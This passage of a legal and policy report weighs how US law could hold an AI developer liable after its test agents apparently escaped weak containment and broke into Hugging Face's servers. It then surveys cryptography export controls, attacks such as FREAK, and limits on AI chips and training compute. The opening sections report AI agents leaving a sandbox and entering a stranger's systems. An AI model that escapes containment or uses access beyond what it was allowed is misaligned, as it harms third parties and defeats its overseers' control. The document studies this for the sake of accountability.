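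Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use the recklessness standard in (a)(5)(B). A company that reduces a hacking model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet has arguably ignored an obvious risk. But that standard applies only to the damage. The access still has to be intentional, as it does under (a)(5)(C), which requires no mental element for the damage. The CFAA has no equivalent of manslaughter, the lesser crime than murder that may apply when someone fires at a target in a badly built shooting range and kills a passer-by. Paragraph (a)(5)(A) doesn't require access, but it does require intentional damage, which is no easier to prove.

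The two court cases that Cohen and colleagues cite do not solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through much of the early internet and crashed many machines. Morris had not meant to crash them, and the court held that the law did not require him to, but he had designed the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that had accidentally damaged a car's system. Porsche had also deliberately sent the update to customers' cars.

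A prosecutor would have a better case if someone at the company had known about the intrusion. An employee who sees that the agents are inside a stranger's server and lets them continue because the results are interesting starts to look like an intruder. Courts also accept deliberate ignorance in place of knowledge if a person believed that something was very probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. Every large AI developer has known since July 2026 that such escapes can happen. If a company ran the same test again with the same weak containment, a resulting break-in would be harder to call an accident, although knowing that a break-in somewhere is possible is not the same as intending one.

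A rule that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason not to look for violations, as the reporting duty for abuse images does. A lab that monitors its agents closely may create evidence that can be used against it. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards, since a careful risk assessment can rebut a claim of recklessness, though a record of warnings that managers ignored would support one.

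The Justice Department's research policy would not help much, because OpenAI was measuring its own models, not testing Hugging Face's security.

The CFAA works much better when somebody deliberately uses an agent to break in. If a fraudster tells an agent to get into a shop's customer database, the fraudster has used a tool to gain access, and the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* supports the charge. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases of this kind, but it cannot change what prosecutors must prove. Cases involving vague instructions will be harder to prosecute. A manager who tells an agent to find out what a competitor charges, "whatever it takes", may not have thought about hacking, and a jury would have to decide what the manager meant.

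### Other ways to hold a developer responsible

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court on 16 November 2026. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, because developing advanced models without necessary safeguards could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public, and that OpenAI misled people with its promises about safety. He wants the court to order changes and make the company give up its profits from the practices. The claims that Boone describes do not require proof that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face. The CFAA would have been of little use to Bonta, because federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases and only those who suffer damage or loss can sue.

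The suit depends much more on what OpenAI could have foreseen than on what it intended. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (AFP, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said that since July it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

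Public nuisance is a flexible theory, which is both a strength and a weakness. It traditionally covers things like a blocked road or a polluted river, and it lets a state seek a court order before more harm occurs. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. Bonta will have to persuade a court that a break-in at one company shows a danger to the public. The deception claim is narrower and depends on what OpenAI promised, so a developer that had said nothing about safety might escape it.

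Hugging Face could sue for negligence. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty, and caused its losses. Proof that other labs ran similar tests would not alone defeat the claim, because American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI's better argument may be that many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The CFAA's ban on suits over negligent software design would not block the claim, because it applies only to suits brought under the CFAA.

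Product liability is a poorer fit because the models that entered Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and Hugging Face had not bought or used them. Florida did include product liability, along with negligence and public nuisance, when it sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms linked to ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, but OpenAI offers ChatGPT to customers.

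All of these theories leave judges to decide, after a break-in, how strong a sandbox should have been. Congress could instead make it a crime to recklessly run an AI system that enters someone else's computer without authorization. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone wanted the intrusion, only that the people in charge knew of a serious risk and accepted it without good reason. A careful lab with a tested sandbox would be fairly safe from liability. The harder cases would involve small users, such as a shop owner who clicks through a page of unread warnings and connects a cheap agent to the internet.

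## Export licences for cryptography

The United States has used licences to restrict cryptography exports since the early Cold War, severely until 2000 and much more lightly after that. An exporter must get permission before sending anything abroad, and the government can refuse without showing that the customer means any harm. Under the CFAA, by contrast, prosecutors act after a break-in and have to prove intent.

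### How software became a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of serious cryptographic equipment were governments. The US government put all of it on the Munitions List, which lists goods that cannot be exported without a State Department licence. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) find this unsurprising, since civilian products such as simple voice scramblers had little in common with military cipher machines. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie helped invent, lets two people who have never shared a secret communicate securely over an open line. Its invention and the spread of business computers created a civilian market in the 1970s, but most cryptography stayed on the Munitions List until 1996.

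The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to slow research on cryptography, with much less success than it later had with products. Vermeer describes a warning from the NSA that a symposium on cryptography would break the arms-export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, Congress held hearings, and the NSA had to settle for researchers voluntarily showing it their papers.

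Exporting cryptographic hardware or software from the United States required a licence if the product could keep information secret, except for most products meant for use in Canada. *Export Controls* (1996), part of a National Research Council study requested by Congress, reports that officials also required a licence for programs that contained no cryptography but let users plug in their own.

An application for an export licence had to name the product and the actual customer, which is awkward for a company that sells through shops and distributors. The State Department decided case by case. The NSA advised it on how sensitive the product and its users were, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Department had no deadline, could refuse simply because an export was against the national interest, and did not have to consider whether the customer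 could buy the same product in another country. Courts did not review its licensing decisions.

Dual-use goods were easier to export than munitions. The Commerce Department licensed them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It had to decide within 120 days, give specific grounds for a refusal, and take foreign competitors into account. Software companies therefore wanted the State Department to transfer authority over their products to Commerce. State generally agreed if a product used keys of no more than 40 bits, but it usually transferred only the object code. Source code remained classified as a munition because buyers could modify it more easily.

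Some customers could still get strong cryptography. Products made only for banking could use keys of any length, and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get licences. But one multinational had trouble installing encryption at its support office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders later apparently copied paper documents and computer files there, and encryption would have limited the damage.

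Disclosing controlled software or technical data to a foreigner inside the United States also counted as an export, so a researcher could risk prosecution by discussing her work at a conference in Boston. The internet made rules based on borders even harder to apply, because someone who puts a file on a public website can't know where its readers live. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) dealt with this by treating the act of making code available to people abroad as an export. The Bureau, which is the part of the Commerce Department that runs the EAR, is now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

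Under the 1996 rule, a professor who posted a short encryption program on her course page had exported it, even if no foreigner ever downloaded it. To avoid this, her site had to check that each visitor's computer was in the United States, warn visitors about export law, and make them confirm that they understood. Her only other option was to get the Bureau's written approval for different precautions.

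### Key length as a legal threshold

Officials needed a way to tell military from civilian cryptography. Diffie and Landau compare the officials' method to sorting guns by calibre, since people hunt with rifles but not with artillery. The method worked less well for ciphers, because a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

They chose the length of the key, a string of ones and zeros, as the measure. A 3-bit key has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try one key after another until the message makes sense. The table shows how long this takes a machine that tries 90 billion keys a second, close to the speed of a machine EFF built in 1998.

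| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Place in export policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Easy to export from the US from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days | Exportable on conditions from 1997, and to most countries without them from the end of 1998 |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years | International limit for mass-market products from 1998 |
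| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years | Exportable to most private customers from 2000 |

An attacker who tries every possible key finds the right one, on average, halfway through the search, so a 56-bit key lasts about 4.6 days. The 64-bit limit came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on lists of goods to control and apply them through their own laws. The members dropped the limit in 2000.

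The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal on two ciphers between the government and the software industry. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the number and thought it was probably a political compromise. The State Department published the technical conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

The 40-bit limit on keys can't have pleased either companies or the NSA. In 1992 a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month, and a company's product plans need to stay secret for longer than that. The NSA had reason to dislike even weak encryption, because its equipment had to select messages for recording in a fraction of a second and could not do so if it had to break a cipher first. Diffie and Landau argue that if a few percent of the world's messages had been encrypted with 40-bit keys, this would have seriously hindered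 the agency.

Encryption within the limit also protected messages less every year. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at a French research institute, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with one $83,000 computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second.

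The 56-bit figure came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. According to EFF, officials were claiming that governments could not break DES, or that reading one message would take months and multimillion-dollar networks of computers. EFF built its machine to disprove this. It connected an ordinary PC to a large array of custom chips and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours, which revealed the message "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

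EFF gave the machine's speed as more than 88 billion keys a second, while Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms that designed it, gives 92 billion. At either speed, it was lucky that the machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. Six months later, the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs connected over the internet found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

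Searching for a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times longer than searching for a 40-bit key on the same computer. But EFF's machine was about 100,000 times faster than the MIT student's computer and cost about three times as much, so within three years the longer key offered less protection than the shorter one had. Much of the gain came from using chips made only for this task. A legislator who sets a limit in bits or computing speed has to allow for specialised hardware as well as ordinary improvements in computers.

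Public-key cryptography needs much longer keys, because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts such as splitting a large number into its prime factors. The 1992 deal allowed keys of up to 512 bits for this type of cryptography. Web servers still accepted keys of that size in 2015.

### From PGP to the relaxation of 2000

In June 1991 someone posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. PGP's keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. He maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and gave no reason in their letter to his lawyer.

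One reason may have been that MIT Press had published PGP's source code on paper, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government had not tried to stop it. A prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why sending a file abroad was a crime when a foreigner could buy the same text in print.

The Bureau's 1996 rule made this distinction official. Source code in a printed book could be exported without a licence, but the same code on a disk needed one. The Bureau reserved the right to control printed code that people could scan. The next year, activists bought the source code of a new version of PGP in 12 volumes, took the 6,000 pages to Norway and scanned them, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported. By August 1997 the code was on a University of Oslo website, according to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*. EFF published the design of its DES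 machine only on paper because of the same rule.

The government also looked for strong encryption that it could still decrypt. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys. Each chip had a built-in key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy. Police with legal authority could get both halves and listen. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap, and few Americans wanted one either. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption.

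In November 1996 the President ordered new controls for the civilian cryptography that was moving from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. Companies had wanted this move for years, but the new controls kept much of the old strictness. The order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), freed officials from the usual duty to consider foreign competitors and gave the Justice Department a vote on export decisions. It justified controlling encryption software by its "functional capacity" rather than by any information it contained. That wording mattered in court, because Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger were challenging the rules as limits on free speech.

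For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to work on "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge. Each company had to submit a business plan and renew its permission every six months. The Bureau of Export Administration dropped this condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, according to its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). By then, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had publicly broken a 56-bit key, and customers were asking for 128 bits.

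Several things made the remaining limits hard to keep. Online shops needed cryptography, and volunteers in many countries were writing open-source software, so there was often no single manufacturer to license. European governments had learned about ECHELON, an American-led interception network, and were less willing to follow Washington's lead. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees, although two of them made it much stricter. Diffie and Landau think the administration changed the rules itself so that Congress would not take away its control.

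The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000 and let companies export products with keys of any length to private customers after a technical review. Companies could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Exports to seven countries that the United States regarded as supporters of terrorism remained banned. People who published open-source code had only to send the Bureau a copy or a web address. Later that year the government further eased exports to 23 countries, after the European Union had freed trade in cryptography among its members and close partners.

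### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

In the 1990s a web server had to work with both American browsers that used strong cryptography and exported browsers that did not. The designers of SSL, the system that protected web connections, therefore included weak "export-grade" options. The browser and the server agreed on which option to use at the start of each connection. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak options, but many servers still accepted them.

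In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which works like this:

1. A user's browser asks a website for a normal, strong connection.
2. An attacker on the same network, perhaps a café's Wi-Fi, changes the request so that it asks for export-grade cryptography.
3. The server sends a 512-bit public key. Because of a bug, the browser accepts this key although it never asked for one.
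4. The attacker splits the 512-bit number into its prime factors, which at the time took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power. Many servers kept using the same key, so the attacker could do this once and reuse the result.
5. The attacker can now read and alter what passes between the user and the website.

When the researchers announced the attack, about 26% of all servers offering encrypted web connections accepted the weak keys, as did about 37% of those with certificates that browsers trusted and 9.6% of the million most popular web domains.

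The Logjam attack followed in May. It used a weakness in the connection protocol itself and targeted Diffie–Hellman key exchange, another type of public-key cryptography. About 8.4% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Most of the affected servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute each. In 2016 another group showed that attackers could use old 40-bit export ciphers to break modern connections, and estimated that a third of encrypted web servers were at risk.

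These figures count vulnerable servers, not actual victims. The weak options existed because of the export rules, but software makers and server operators share the blame for leaving them in place for fifteen years.

Vermeer gives the later example of TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries. In 2023 researchers revealed that one of its ciphers, which its designers had weakened for export, secretly cut an 80-bit key to 32 bits. At the speed of EFF's 1998 machine, trying every 32-bit key takes about a twentieth of a second. TETRA is a European standard, so American export rules were not the only ones that led to weaker encryption.

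### Did the controls fail?

Many people regard the policy as a plain failure, and they have good evidence for its later years. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had identified 1,181 cryptographic products worldwide. Anyone with modest skills could download good software, and major powers made their own ciphers. Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add it and resell the program. RSA Data Security, a leading American maker of cryptographic software, announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

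The list of 1,181 products is weaker evidence than it looks. The company had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. When the National Research Council read some foreign brochures and manuals, it found serious flaws, such as a British product that accepted a single character as a key. American security products were not necessarily better. But most customers wanted encryption built into a browser or word processor, and a government study in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software that included encryption.

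This supports the opposing view that the controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary users. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so a limit on their products affected most of the market. It also affected Americans, although no law restricted the encryption they could use within the United States. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in shops but limited the online version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Most American users chose the online version. Microsoft planned to ship a version of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default, and the Council expected many American users never to change it.

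Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but conceded that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. For much of that time, though, few private customers wanted cryptography anyway.

The length of the delay is much harder to estimate. The Council noted that cryptography was also rare inside the United States, and thought this was probably due in part to a lack of interest in security. Events since 2000 support this view. Firefox users did not load more than half of their pages over encrypted connections until early 2017, and export rules can't explain most of that wait. Website owners had to pay for certificates, feared that encryption would slow their servers, and often saw no need for it.

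The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary commercial products by several years in the 1990s. Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. The Council thought the ultimate goal was to keep strong cryptography away from the targets of American intelligence, and some of the most important targets already had it. But intelligence officials told the Council that they expected to lose access in the long run and were trying to gain time. The licensing process also let the government learn about new products and influence their design. How much intelligence the United States gained is secret, so outsiders can assess the harms much more easily than the benefits. The harms include weaker security for Americans and, in Vermeer's view, lasting distrust of the NSA. He also found some evidence of significant losses for American software companies.

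### The rules that remain

The United States still controls cryptography exports, but most exporters now face paperwork rather than refusal. Every item on the Commerce Department's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which determines the rules that apply to it. Cryptographic hardware comes under 5A002 and software under 5D002. These entries cover most products that keep data confidential with ordinary keys longer than 56 bits or common types of public key longer than 512 bits, thresholds that date from the 1990s. Products that only check a user's identity are exempt, as are many in which encryption plays a minor part, such as a washing machine that connects to a phone.

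Exporters can send most 5A002 and 5D002 products abroad under License Exception ENC without applying for an individual licence. Companies classify many of these products themselves and send BIS a list once a year. For more sensitive products, such as equipment for large communication networks, they must submit technical details and usually wait 30 days. Some sales to foreign governments still need a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

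The rules for mass-market products are lighter still. A product qualifies if the public can buy it through ordinary retail channels, users can't easily change its cryptography, and they can install it without much help from the supplier. It then falls under ECCN 5A992 or 5D992, and the company can export it to most countries without a licence or a licence exception.

Published source code is almost free of control. Since March 2021, a student who writes her own version of a standard cipher can post it online without telling anyone. If she invents a new cipher and posts the code, she must email BIS and the NSA the web address. The distinction between printed and electronic code no longer matters much, at least for code that anyone can download.

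BIS's licensing powers reach well beyond cryptography. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department required Anthropic in June 2026 to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced AI models.

### Controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members extended their export control lists to tools for breaking into computers. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to take or change data or make the device run an outsider's instructions.

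Export controls on intrusion software cover the systems that people use to create, deliver and operate it, and the technical knowledge for developing it. They do not cover the software itself. If they did, a journalist with spyware on her phone might be exporting a controlled item each time she crossed a border.

The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused trouble because defenders need the same knowledge. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a Korean phone and writes a small program to prove the flaw can be exploited. When she explains the program to the manufacturer, she may be exporting controlled technology. In May 2015 BIS proposed to require licences to export these items to every country except Canada. It also planned a general policy of refusing licences for some products that could exploit unknown flaws.

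Security companies and researchers sent BIS more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Large companies said they would need many licences just to share information among their own offices, often within hours of an attack. BIS did not adopt the draft. American negotiators went back to the other Wassenaar members, who agreed in December 2017 to exclude from the controls the exchange of technical knowledge for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

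BIS issued a narrower rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. It created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that covers most sales to most countries. Exporters still need licences for many sales to government customers in countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, and for some sales to private customers in China and Russia. They can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission.

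The 2021 rule suits dual-use software better than the 2015 draft because it depends on who the customer is and what the exporter knows. A company can sell a network-testing tool to a German bank without prior approval, but needs approval to sell the same tool to a Chinese ministry. A licence requirement has little effect, however, on a company that develops and sells its tools outside the United States. Two weeks after publishing the rule, BIS put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on a trade blacklist. The agency could not license NSO's sales from Israel, so it restricted what American suppliers could sell to NSO.

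## Limits measured in computing power

Export officials used key length to restrict strong cryptography without having to ask what anyone meant to encrypt. They have restricted powerful computers in much the same way, by requiring a licence for machines above a certain speed. A computer's speed is easier to check than its intended use, because the same machine can forecast the weather or help to design a nuclear warhead, and a customer may lie about which it is for.

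### Supercomputers in the 1990s

In the 1990s the Commerce Department measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from a machine's design. MTOPS indicated raw performance, not how well the machine would run a particular program, according to *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO audits the government for Congress and was renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004.

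From January 1996 the rules depended on which of four tiers the destination was in:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence.
- Tier 2, which included countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian customers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military ones from 2,000.
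- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

The government kept raising the thresholds because ordinary computers kept catching up with them. The tier 3 figures changed most:

| Announced or in force | Civilian customers (MTOPS) | Military customers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
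| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in six years. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limit, a shop in India would have needed an American licence to import many of them.

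Apple's Power Mac G4 exceeded a US export-control threshold for computing power when it was launched in August 1999. Congress had required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to a tier 3 country. They needed a licence if the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days. President Clinton had announced a higher threshold in July, but the law delayed the change by about six months. Apple ran a television advertisement showing the computer surrounded by tanks and boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon. It was actually a dual-use product that needed extra paperwork for export to some countries.

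GAO judged the whole system ineffective in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The thresholds applied to single machines, but people had linked readily available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for tier 3. A buyer could order ten uncontrolled machines of 7,000 MTOPS each and connect them. Staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, although a cluster was harder to run than a supercomputer because its operators had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically.

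Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" for deciding which machines needed licences, because it did not suit new processor designs. The Commerce Department's advisers had looked at three other measures, and none solved the clustering problem. GAO also criticised the President's reports to Congress because they discussed which single computers other countries could buy and ignored what those countries could build from smaller ones.

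The government had replaced MTOPS with Weighted TeraFLOPS by the time of GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). This measure counts trillions of high-precision calculations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75. An ordinary processor that did 10 billion such calculations a second scored 0.003, so a machine needed 250 of them to reach the limit. The new measure described large machines better, but a buyer could still link computers bought separately.

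### Chips and total processing performance

Since October 2022, the main American limits have applied to the chips that people use to train and run AI models, and China has been the chief target. BIS measures these chips by total processing performance:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives about the same score. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

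| Date | Main threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 TPP, if the chip can also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second | Nvidia's A100, with about 5,000 TPP, needs a licence for China |
| November 2023 | 4,800 TPP at any connection speed, or 1,600 TPP with a performance density of 5.92 | The H800, with the H100's TPP and slower connections, now needs one too |
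| January 2026 | For China, BIS considers applications case by case below 21,000 TPP, if memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Nvidia can apply to sell its H200 |

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a manufacturer could divide one large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and the customer could join them together. Clustering posed the same problem in the 1990s on a much larger scale.

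Nvidia repeatedly designed products to fit the limits. After the 2022 rule, it made the H800 for China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2023) then revised the rule and added a lower band of controlled chips, those with at least 2,400 TPP and a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 2,370 TPP and a density of 2.9, just outside both. It also had very fast memory, which is valuable for running a trained model but does not affect TPP. BIS required a licence for the H20 anyway in April 2025, then agreed in July to grant licences. The 2023 limits even covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and Nvidia produced a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

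The January 2026 policy adds a memory test and several conditions. A product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, an independent laboratory must check each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could usually rent one in another country. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed abroad, in Malaysia for example, and only the customer's data and results crossed the Chinese border.

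The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips or servers now needs a licence if they know that the items are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from the listed countries. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

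The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. A data centre that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, while renting out 800 would provide 12.6 million and exceed it.

A group of 760 H100s has substantial computing power, but it is small by the standards of the largest AI developers. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, a typical rate for training, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. They would take about 385 days to reach 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. With 8-bit numbers they could do it in about half the time, but their TPP would be the same, because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length.

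Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes several provisions meant to stop people getting around the number:

- Linked data centres count together if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two such sites that each rent 400 H100s to a Chinese company are over the threshold.
- The rule also applies if the use changes later. An operator who bought chips for a German customer needs a licence before switching them to a Chinese one above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export.
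- Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not help. Export law often ignores a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but not here.

Operators that provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future exports to them. BIS decides applications case by case and has not announced a general policy of refusal.

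The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that customers must use the computing power exclusively for this purpose and that reporting requirements apply. The exemption makes the rule harder to apply than a simple chip count, because an operator who relies on it also has to know what its customer is running on the chips.

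A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if exporters file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also formally abolishes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule was a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

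### Objections to the remote access rule

Some objections concern how the government made the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) reports that BIS issued it without first asking for public comments, although BIS is accepting them until 19 January 2027. BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, who said they had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

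Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call some of the government's statements about earlier data centre projects "contestable". BIS had told companies for years that remote access was outside its rules, so it would be unfair to treat operators who relied on this as violators. The lawyers also suggest that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Companies have good reason to do so, since operators may have to separate the equipment that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

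Other governments have objected to the rule's effects. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects that depend on Chinese demand may now be at risk. Malaysia's trade minister asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he had concerns about the rule but that Malaysia needed American investment. He said he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their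 own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

BIS has some leverage over governments that tolerate evasion, and is considering import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for their countries. But a Chinese company might still rent 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, none of which would exceed the threshold. Training one model across separate sites is slower and harder than training it in one place, much as clusters in 2000 were harder to run than supercomputers. If the company connected the sites to work as one, BIS could argue that they were linked, but each operator would have to know about the others.

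### Thresholds for training AI models

TPP measures how fast chips can work, while laws on AI developers are based on the total number of operations used to train a model, whether the training takes a week or a year. For a typical language model, this total is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in its training text. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the EU's threshold, and would be just over it with 17 trillion tokens.

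| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties in force since August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. |
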